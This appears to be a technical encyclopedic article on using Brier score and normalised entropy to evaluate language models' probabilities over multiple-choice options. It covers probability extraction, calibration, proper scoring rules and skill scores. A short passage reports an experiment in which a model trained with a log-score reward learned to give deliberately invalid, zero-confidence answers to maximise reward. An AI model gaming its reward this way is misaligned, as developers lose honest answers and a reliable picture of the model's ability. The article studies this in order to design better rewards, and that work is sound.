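# Brier score and normalised entropy as measures of a language model's probabilities over answer options

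## How answer probabilities are obtained and scored

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's most probable option is correct. Accuracy depends only on which option is most probable, so a model that puts 40% on the correct option and 20% on each of three others gets the same score as one that puts 99% on the correct option.

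The Brier score and normalised entropy both use the probabilities of all the answer options. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, compares these probabilities with the correct answer. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, regardless of which one is correct. Both scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the probabilities were obtained, because evaluators use several methods that give different results.

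### From tokens to an answer distribution

Language models handle text as tokens: words, fragments of words or single characters, drawn from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw number called a logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

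pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". Obtaining a probability for each option then takes four steps.

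1. Run the model once on this prompt and take the logits for the next token.
2. Apply softmax over the whole vocabulary. Say the result is 0.56 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.04 for D. The other 0.20 lies on tokens such as "The" or a line break.
3. Keep the four letters and drop everything else. Their probabilities add up to 0.80.
4. Divide each by that sum, which gives 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05.

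The answer distribution is the set of probabilities a model gives to the K options of a question, rescaled to sum to one. Its largest entry is the top-option probability, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). For a question with four lettered options, applying softmax to only the logits of the four option letters gives the same distribution, because the softmax denominator over the full vocabulary cancels in the rescaling. For example, logits of 5.00, 3.75, 2.36 and 2.36 give probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05.

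Rescaling hides how much probability fell outside the options. Suppose a second model gives the letters 0.007, 0.002, 0.0005 and 0.0005. Its answer distribution is identical to the first model's, although 99% of its probability lay on something else, perhaps the opening of a refusal or an explanation. Any measure computed from the answer distribution therefore has the same value for both models. Readers can tell them apart if the evaluator reports the sum from step 3 alongside the score.

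The options can also appear to have very little probability because someone looked up the wrong tokens. In most vocabularies, the letter A with a space before it and the letter A without one are different tokens. Someone who looks up the wrong variant may be rescaling four tiny numbers, and the resulting distribution will look ordinary. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) warn that splitting the prompt and the answer into tokens separately may not match how such text was split in training. They develop the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source library for running such tests, and their remedy is to move any space at the end of the prompt into the answer.

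### Scoring letters and scoring full answers

Instead of comparing letters, an evaluator can compare the texts of the options. An option such as "a jar of pickles" spans several tokens, so its probability is a product of token probabilities, or, in logarithms, a sum:

log P(y | x) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁)

In the procedure Biderman and colleagues describe, the evaluator appends the answer text y to the prompt x, runs the model once, and adds up the log-probability of each answer token given the tokens before it. The model's answer is the option with the highest total. Scoring the full text of the options can take one run per option, while a single run is enough to score all the option letters.

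Raw probabilities tend to favour short answers, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one. Biderman and colleagues describe two common corrections: dividing the log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, or by its length in bytes, which does not depend on how a particular model splits text. Suppose one option has a log-probability of −6 over three tokens and another has −8 over eight tokens. Rescaling their raw probabilities to sum to one gives 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing by length in tokens changes the log-probabilities to −2 and −1, which rescale to 0.27 and 0.73, so the second option now ranks first.

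Correcting for length can change the options' probabilities without changing their ranking, in which case accuracy stays the same. Suppose two options each have five tokens, with log-probabilities of −5 for the correct one and −10 for the wrong one. Using these raw values, the correct option has a probability of 0.993. Dividing them by length first gives −1 and −2, which lowers that probability to 0.73. A Brier score or an entropy computed from full answer texts therefore depends on the correction, and a reader needs to know which one the evaluator used.

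The second complication is that a model divides its probability among all the ways of phrasing an idea, of which the test lists only one, as Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) observed in *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The sensible option on the list is "Whirlpool bath", but "Bathtub" is also a good answer and a much more common phrase, so it draws probability away from the listed wording. They also report that GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, picked "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picked "Canada" when the right answer was written as "U.S. of A."

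Their correction divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt from the same kind of task:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral prompt)

For CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the neutral prompt is "? the answer is:". An option's score is its probability after the question divided by its probability after the neutral prompt, so it is high when the question makes the option much more likely. These ratios can exceed one, so they are not probabilities. Rescaling them to sum to one gives the answer distribution the model would have if all the options had been equally likely before the question. This distribution is reasonable to measure, but it differs from the raw probabilities.

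Correcting for prior probability often raises accuracy but sometimes lowers it, and no single method is best on every test. With the largest GPT-3 model, Holtzman and colleagues measured accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, at 33.2% from raw probabilities, 43.8% after averaging over length, and 58.0% after correcting for prior probability. On HellaSwag, which asks for the right continuation of a passage, the same three methods gave 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%.

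Letters avoid both complications. A letter is normally one token, so it needs no length correction, and it has no synonyms to compete with. Scoring letters also requires printing all the options in the prompt, which changes the task. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with the option "puppy". That option is correct if the others are "chicken" and "lizard" but wrong if one of them is "elephant", so scoring it alone makes little sense. GPT-4o classified 31% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, as having this problem. When Borchmann switched from scoring each option alone to displaying them all and scoring letters, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, rose from 64% to 93% on ARC Challenge and from 48% to 89% on OpenBookQA.

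That comparison changes both what the prompt contains and which strings the evaluator scores. Biderman and colleagues separated the two on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects with four options per question, by displaying the options in both conditions and varying only the scored strings. Mistral-7B reached 58.6% with letters and 48.3% with full texts. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older and weaker model, scored 24.5% with letters, which is about chance, and 27.6% with full texts. The gap was larger on ARC Challenge, where GPT-NeoX-20B scored 26.6% with letters and 38.0% when the evaluators compared full texts without displaying the options. It therefore had some knowledge of the subject that its letter score did not reflect. A flat distribution over letters from a weak model may mean that the model cannot connect letters with answers, so it does not show that the model is ignorant of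 the subject.

Scoring letters also did well in a wider comparison by Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*. They tested five methods on four models, using questions about irony, humour, metaphor and other non-literal language. The methods were scoring letters, scoring full answer texts, free writing, numerical ratings, and measuring the similarity between the model's internal representations of question and answer. Scoring letters gave the best results for three of the models, while free writing did slightly better for the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The test was small, with 20 to 40 items for each phenomenon, and Tsvilodub and colleagues emphasise that the methods disagreed, which leaves researchers free to pick the one that suits them. Scoring letters also has a weakness, because models can favour a label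 or a position, often the letter A, whatever the option contains.

### Reading, counting and asking

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator can read the model's probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can do so for every token. If the model runs on a company's servers, the evaluator can read only the probabilities that the company's interface returns. If those are not enough, the evaluator can instead count the model's answers when the question is repeated, or ask the model how confident it is.

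Counting means asking the model the same question many times, with random sampling switched on, and taking each option's share of the answers as its probability. If seven of ten answers are A, A gets a probability of 0.7. The estimate is coarse, with a standard error at a true probability of 0.7 of about 0.14 for ten answers and 0.05 for a hundred. Sampling noise also biases both measures. It adds Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N to the expected Brier score, where N is the number of answers. For the distribution (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) with A correct, the true score is 0.135, but the average score from ten answers is about 0.18. The entropy estimate is too low on average, because rare options often don't appear in the sample and the distribution looks more concentrated than it is.

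Counts also depend on the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before softmax. At temperature 1, the counts estimate the model's own probabilities. At 0.5, the same model would return the four options in proportions of roughly 0.92, 0.07, 0.005 and 0.005, a more confident distribution with no change in what the model has learned.

Counting answers over repeated runs has an advantage for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The written reasoning usually determines the answer, so the probability of the answer letter that follows is close to one. That probability is conditional on one line of reasoning. Repeated runs also capture cases where different reasoning leads to a different letter.

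The method that takes the fewest resources is to ask the model to write down a percentage, either for each option or only for its chosen answer. This percentage is generated text and need not match the token probabilities or the answer frequencies over repeated runs. If there are more than two options and the model gives a percentage only for its chosen answer, the evaluator cannot compute the entropy, because it is unknown how the remaining probability divides among the other options.

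At the end of 2026, the main commercial interfaces offer few ways to read a model's answer probabilities directly. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log probabilities or custom temperatures. For the wider GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack this setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, so developers can read their probabilities, but only when the models answer without reasoning first.

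Anthropic's compatibility layer lets developers call Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that response field empty. An evaluator can still estimate probabilities by sampling repeatedly and counting the answers, but this is slow because each call returns exactly one answer. Through this layer, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, so an evaluator cannot accidentally concentrate the counts on the likeliest answers by setting a lower one.

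*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, July 2025) announced that the Gemini interface on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. A year later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the user J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum that the feature worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A reply described this as intended for the 3.x models. Even when an interface returns top alternatives, it gives no value for an option letter that falls below the cut-off, so the evaluator has to treat that letter's probability as zero or guess it.

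Studies that read full answer distributions mostly use open-weight models or older commercial ones, while studies of the newest commercial models mostly count how often each answer appears in repeated samples or ask the model to state its probabilities.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

An evaluator with answer distributions for a set of questions can measure several useful properties, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability. The next two properties concern confidence, which is usually the probability of the top option and otherwise the percentage the model wrote down.

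Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

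ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total number of answers. If one bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and another holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.55, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The best possible score is zero, and the result depends somewhat on how the evaluator draws the bins.

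Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if a model gives confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 to two right answers and 0.7 and 0.4 to two wrong ones, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

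Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, or vice versa. A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Halving every confidence a model reports may ruin its calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same.

### The Brier score, the log score and normalised entropy

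The Brier score applies to a single question. It is the sum over all options of the squared gap between the option's probability and 1 if the option is correct, or 0 if it is not:

Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability of option k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. The score runs from 0, when the model puts all its probability on the correct option, to 2, when it puts all of it on a single wrong one. Evaluators average the score over the questions in a test. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

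Some studies have only the model's confidence c in its chosen answer, so they use the chosen-answer Brier score, which is (c − 1)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. This score ranges from 0 to 1. Papers tend to call both this and the full score "the Brier score", but their values are not interchangeable. With two options, the full score is twice the chosen-answer score. With more options there is no fixed ratio, because the full score also depends on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other options.

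The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct option:

log score = −ln p(correct)

A lower log score is also better, and 0 is perfect. The log score goes to infinity as the probability of the correct option goes to zero, which makes it awkward when probabilities are estimated by counting answers. If the correct option never appears in ten tries, the log score is infinite, while the Brier score cannot exceed 2.

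Normalised entropy leaves the correct answer out. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, is largest when all options are equally likely. Its maximum is ln K, so dividing by ln K puts questions with different numbers of options on the same range:

normalised entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

An option with zero probability adds nothing to the entropy sum. Normalised entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all the options have equal probabilities.

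Take three models that answer the same question, with four options and A correct.

| Answer distribution (A, B, C, D) | Top option | Brier score | Log score | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) | A, right | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | A, right | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| (0.03, 0.95, 0.01, 0.01) | B, wrong | 1.84 | 3.51 | 0.18 |

For the first model, the Brier score is (0.70 − 1)² + 0.20² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.135. The second model also picks A, so the two are equally accurate on this question, but its Brier score is more than three times as high. Its entropy of 0.96 is close to that of a model with no preference.

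The third model's Brier score is near the maximum of 2. Nearly all of it comes from two terms, 0.94 for the probability missing from A and 0.90 for the probability placed on B. The model also has by far the lowest entropy, because entropy measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, regardless of which option is correct. Someone without an answer key who trusted the model with the lowest entropy would choose B, the only wrong answer among the three models.

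## What the two measures reward and how they are put on a common scale

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed his score because existing ways of grading forecasts tempted forecasters to report something other than what they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he explained that forecasters often find it easier to analyse how a forecast will affect their grade than to analyse the weather. He wanted a formula under which forecasters would do best to report what they believed.

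Brier illustrated the formula with ten forecasts of rain or no rain, which together scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and gave rain a probability of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. One who used a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.44.

Brier also compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies in a longer series of 85 forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters had given rain a probability below 20%, but only half the time when they had given it 80% or more. He concluded that they should adjust their probability scale, but that good agreement with the frequencies was not enough to make forecasts useful. A low score also requires many forecasts near 0 or 1. Later statisticians split the score into parts for calibration and discrimination.

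### Why the believed probabilities have the best expected score

Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". The proof is short. Suppose the options have true probabilities q₁, …, q_K and the forecaster reports p₁, …, p_K. Option k is correct with probability qₖ, in which case it adds (pₖ − 1)² to the score. Otherwise it adds pₖ². Its expected contribution is

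qₖ(pₖ − 1)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ − qₖ²

Adding this up over the options, whose true probabilities sum to one, gives

expected Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)² + 1 − Σₖ qₖ²

The term 1 − Σₖ qₖ² depends only on the true probabilities, so the forecaster cannot change it. The other term is zero when the report equals the true probabilities and positive for every other report. The same algebra holds if q stands for the forecaster's beliefs, so reporting those beliefs gives the lowest score the forecaster can expect.

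The table applies this to a question whose four options have true probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. It also shows the log score, accuracy, and the linear score, which is the probability assigned to the correct option. Lower is better for the Brier and log scores, and higher is better for the other two.

| Reported probabilities | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected linear score | Expected accuracy |
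|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.465 | 0.87 | 0.535 | 0.70 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.60 | infinite | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The true probabilities have the best expected Brier and log scores. Of the second and third reports, one is too confident and the other too cautious, but they have the same squared distance from the true probabilities and therefore the same expected Brier score.

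*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) is the standard modern treatment of proper scores. It calls a score proper if no report has a better expected score than the probabilities the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The theory is much older, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the first general description, in 1956, of all proper scores for a finite set of outcomes.

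When two options have true probabilities q and 1 − q, a forecaster who reports them honestly expects a Brier score of 2q(1 − q), which forms an arch when plotted against q. The expected score for any fixed report p is a straight line that touches the arch at q = p and lies above it everywhere else. A forecaster who reports p when the truth is q therefore expects a score that is higher, and so worse, by the vertical distance between the line and the arch. Any other arch that curves throughout also produces a strictly proper score, and the arch of Shannon entropy produces the log score.

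Properness matters even though a language model does not adjust its probabilities to get a better score, because developers use scores to choose between models, prompts and temperatures. An improper score could lead them to choose settings that make the probabilities worse.

### Accuracy and the linear score

Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery point out. In the table, three very different reports have an expected accuracy of 0.70 because they all give the same option the highest probability. Misreporting probabilities never raises expected accuracy, and it can lower it only by changing which option comes first.

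The linear score is worse because it gives a false report a better expected score than the true one. Its expected value is Σₖ qₖpₖ, an average of the true probabilities weighted by the reported ones. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest value, so the best report puts all the weight on the most likely option. In the example, this raises the expected score from 0.535 to 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery show that the same happens with forecasts of continuous quantities. When the true distribution is a bell curve, reporting a narrow spike at its centre has a better expected score than reporting the curve itself.

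The squares in Brier's formula are therefore essential. With absolute differences instead, the correct option would contribute 1 − p(correct), and the wrong options together would contribute the same amount. The total would be 2(1 − p(correct)), which is the linear score reversed in direction and rescaled.

Developers of language models use something close to the linear score in training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and an algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward is commonly 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model samples from its answer distribution, its average reward on a question equals the probability it gives the correct option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this objective is not a proper scoring rule and that a model trained on it is likely to become overconfident.

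The paper also describes an alternative reward, from an open reimplementation of a commercial training method, that corrects the problem by subtracting the probability of the sampled answer. A right answer that the model gave with probability 0.95 earns 0.05, and a wrong one given with the same probability costs 0.95. Write cₐ = 1 if answer a is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average update to the model's parameters then follows

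Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)²

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the parameters change. The right-hand side is half the downhill gradient of the Brier score. Training on this reward therefore reduces the Brier score on average, even though each step uses only one sampled answer. When the developers know the correct option, they can also minimise the Brier score directly and avoid the sampling noise.

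In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, it answered 63.0% of test questions correctly, but its stated confidence was almost always above 90%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37.

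They then had the model state a confidence during training and subtracted the chosen-answer Brier score from the reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1%, and the ECE fell to 0.03. On six other tests, the ECE averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model with the simpler reward.

This is good evidence that a proper score in the reward improves calibration, but weaker evidence that the right-or-wrong reward causes overconfidence. The untrained model was already very overconfident, with an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.40 on the other tests. The right-or-wrong reward also did not depend on the stated confidence, so it did not penalise overconfidence.

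### Penalties for a near-zero probability on the truth

The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper, but they differ greatly when a model gives almost no probability to the correct option. The table shows the worst case for the Brier score, in which the model puts all the remaining probability on a single wrong option.

| Probability of the correct option | Brier score | Log score |
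|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 1.996 | 6.91 |
| 0.000001 | 2.00 | 13.82 |
| 0 | 2 | infinite |

When the probability given to the correct answer falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the Brier score rises by only 0.04, while the log score rises by 9.2. Because the Brier score differs so little between "very unlikely" and "practically impossible", the log score is the better choice if someone will rely on very small probabilities, for example to rule out a rare but dangerous diagnosis.

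The log score's sensitivity is a drawback when the answer key contains mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 1% of questions, and a good model gives the option marked correct a probability of one in a million on each of them. Those questions add about 0.14 to the model's mean log score, which could be a large part of the total, but at most 0.02 to its mean Brier score.

For two options, a theorem of Schervish that Gneiting and Raftery discuss explains the difference between the Brier and log scores. Users might each check a model's answer whenever its probability of being right falls below a personal threshold t, which depends on how harmful an error would be compared with the effort of checking. Every proper score is a weighted sum of the losses that such users would suffer. The Brier score weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally, while the log score weights each by 1/(t(1 − t)).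 In the log score, a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 0.5.

The scores also differ in how they treat the wrong options. The log score depends only on the probability of the correct option. If that is 0.40, the log score is 0.92 however the model divides the other 0.60. The Brier score is 0.48 if the model spreads the remainder evenly over three wrong options, and 0.72 if the model puts it all on one. Statisticians disagree about which behaviour is better. Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability at the true value should matter when judging a scientist's conclusions, and he proved that, under certain conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score with this property. Gneiting and Raftery consider his premise debatable.

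In training, the unlimited penalty can have an odd effect. Damani and colleagues worked out the average reward for a model that gives an answer with a probability p of being right and states its confidence honestly. If the reward is correctness minus the chosen-answer Brier score, the average is p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with p. With the log score in its place, the average is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

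This is 0 at p = 0, falls to −0.31 near p = 0.27, and stays negative until p is about 0.65. So if the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns a higher average reward than an honest attempt.

In one experiment, a model had to predict the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities, after seeing at most five earlier draws. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The version trained with the log score did so almost every time, which gave it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0%. The version trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

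This collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, where the log score gave slightly worse results than the Brier score, with 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07. The trick also works only when the model can choose which answer its confidence refers to. It cannot do so when the log score is computed from the full answer distribution, because the probabilities over the listed options must sum to one.

### Entropy as an expected score

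Entropy and the log score are closely related. If the true probabilities are q and a model reports p, its expected log score is

−Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ + Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

The first term on the right is the Shannon entropy of the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. If the model's probabilities are correct (q = p), only the entropy remains. The entropy of an answer distribution is therefore the log score the model would get on average if its probabilities were correct.

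The Brier score's counterpart to entropy is its expected value when q = p, which is 1 − Σₖ pₖ². This is the chance that two answers sampled independently from the distribution will differ. Brier's 1950 paper gives the same formula for the score of a forecaster who always reports the observed frequencies.

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score if the model's probabilities are right | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | 1 − Σ pₖ² |
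| Added cost if the true probabilities are q | Σ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ) | Σ (pₖ − qₖ)² |
| Expected score for (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05), if right | 0.87 | 0.465 |
| Expected score for (0.03, 0.95, 0.01, 0.01), if right | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The last row is the model from the previous section that put 95% on a wrong option. Its probabilities implied an expected log score of 0.25, but its actual log score was 3.51. One question proves little, since even a well-calibrated model is sometimes confidently wrong. Over many questions, however, the difference between the two averages shows whether a model is overconfident on average:

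confidence gap = mean log score − mean entropy

A positive gap means the model did worse than its own probabilities implied, so it was too confident, and a negative gap means it was too cautious. The entropy must be unnormalised, in the same units as the log score. For example, a model with a mean normalised entropy of 0.30 on four-option questions has a mean entropy of 0.30 × ln 4 = 0.42. If its mean log score is 0.70, the gap is 0.70 − 0.42 = 0.28.

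The gap also shows which way to change the temperature. Lowering the temperature slightly is the same as multiplying every logit by a number slightly above 1, and it makes the answer distribution sharper. As the multiplier rises from 1, the mean log score changes at a rate exactly equal to the gap. If the gap is positive, sharpening makes the score worse, so a slightly higher temperature improves it. The gap is zero at the temperature with the lowest mean log score.

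Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model "entropy calibrated" if its average entropy equals its average log score. They applied this idea to whole passages of text, testing four families of models on Wikipedia articles, stories and computer code. Before training to follow instructions, the models had much higher entropy than log scores, and the gap widened as the text grew longer. The training lowered the entropy, worsened the log score and left the largest models with too little entropy.

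We cannot use those results to predict what will happen on multiple-choice questions. In a long passage, one unusual word makes the next words less predictable, so errors accumulate, which cannot happen when the answer is a single letter.

A gap of zero does not prove that a model is calibrated, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. With two options, if a model gives its answers a probability of p and a fraction a of them are right, the gap is

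(p − a) · ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a model gives its answer 90% on half the questions and is right on 80% of them, and gives its answer 75% on the other half and is right on 95% of them. The first half contributes a gap of 0.10 × ln 9 = 0.22, and the second contributes −0.20 × ln 3 = −0.22. The overall gap is exactly zero, although the model's ECE is 0.15. So choosing the best temperature removes the gap but doesn't necessarily calibrate the model.

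Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their average condition is weaker than requiring the entropy to match the log score at every level of entropy. An evaluator can come closer to testing the stronger condition by grouping questions with similar entropy and computing the gap between entropy and log score in each group.

Statisticians have used the Brier version of this comparison since 1986, when Spiegelhalter turned it into a test of calibration. Let p be the predicted probability of an event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The difference between the observed and expected squared error is

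(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

The test adds up these differences and divides the sum by the standard deviation it would have if the predictions were calibrated. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) describes the test as one of the most widely used formal calibration tests, partly because it needs no bins.

The factor (1 − 2p) is zero at p = 0.5, so the test cannot detect any error in predictions of exactly 50%, even if the event happens 90% of the time. The log version has the same limitation, because ln(p / (1 − p)) is also zero there. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), Spiegelhalter's test gave weaker signals than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups predictions into bins, when researchers deliberately worsened a classifier's calibration.

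A calibrated model's mean Brier score equals the mean of 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which can be anywhere from 0, if the model always gives the correct answer probability 1, to the score for giving every option the same probability. The Brier score is therefore not itself a measure of calibration, although *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) notes that some researchers treat it as one.

### Brier scores for different numbers of options

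Equal probabilities give a Brier score of 0.50 on a two-option question, but a score of 0.50 on a ten-option question is clearly better than equal probabilities would give. A model that gives each of K options a probability of 1/K has a gap of 1 − 1/K on the correct option and 1/K on each of the others, so its Brier score is (K − 1)/K. The table shows how this score and other reference points change with the number of options.

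| | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of equal probabilities, (K − 1)/K | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| The same, divided by 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| Expected chosen-answer Brier score of equal probabilities, (K − 1)/K² | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Log score of equal probabilities, ln K | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.30 |
| Lowest possible Brier skill score | −3.00 | −1.67 | −1.22 |
| Accuracy at which complete confidence has a skill score of 0 | 75% | 62.5% | 55% |

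Some researchers divide the Brier score by 2 so that it runs from 0 to 1. This is harmless but does not solve the problem, because the score for equal probabilities still rises with K. For the chosen-answer Brier score, it falls as K grows, so guessing among ten options looks nearly perfect. This is one of several faults of that version.

Weather forecasters solved the problem with skill scores, which measure how far a forecast has moved from a reference towards perfection. For the Brier score the formula is

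skill score = 1 − Brier score / reference Brier score

In Brier's rain example, with the constant forecast of 30% as the reference, the skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55. For multiple-choice questions the natural reference is equal probabilities, which gives the Brier skill score:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score × K/(K − 1)

The three models in the previous section had Brier scores of 0.135, 0.48 and 1.84 on a four-option question. Their skill scores are 0.82, 0.36 and −1.46. A negative value means that equal probabilities would have scored better.

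The top of this scale is always 1 and chance level is always 0, but the bottom depends on K. The worst possible Brier score is 2 for any number of options, so the lowest skill score is 1 − 2K/(K − 1). A confident mistake on a two-option question can therefore lower an average much more than one on a ten-option question.

The last row of the table follows from the same fact. A model that always puts 100% on one option has a mean Brier score of twice its error rate. At 60% accuracy its Brier score is 0.80, which gives a skill score of −0.60 with two options, −0.07 with four and 0.11 with ten. On a four-option test, this model therefore scores worse than one that gives every option equal probability, even though it is right 60% of the time and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

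Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, because the reference score usually depends on what happened. For example, a constant 30% forecast of rain scores differently in a wet month and a dry one. A forecaster can therefore improve their expected skill score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier skill score, this advantage disappears as the number of forecasts grows. There is no such advantage when the reference is equal probabilities, because their Brier score is (K − 1)/K whichever option is correct. The skill score is then 1 minus a constant multiple of the Brier score.

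Equal probabilities are a weak reference if the answer key is unbalanced. Suppose A is correct on 40% of questions and B, C and D on 20% each. A model that always reports these frequencies has a mean Brier score of 1 − (0.16 + 3 × 0.04) = 0.72 and a skill score of 0.04, even though it ignores the questions. Shuffling the options removes this advantage.

If a test mixes questions with different numbers of options, the evaluator also has to decide whether to average before or after computing skill scores. For example, a two-option question with a Brier score of 0.50 has a skill score of 0, and a ten-option question with a Brier score of 0.09 has a skill score of 0.90. The average of the two skill scores is 0.45. Averaging the Brier scores and the reference scores first gives 1 − 0.295/0.70 = 0.58. Both methods are defensible, but their results are not comparable.

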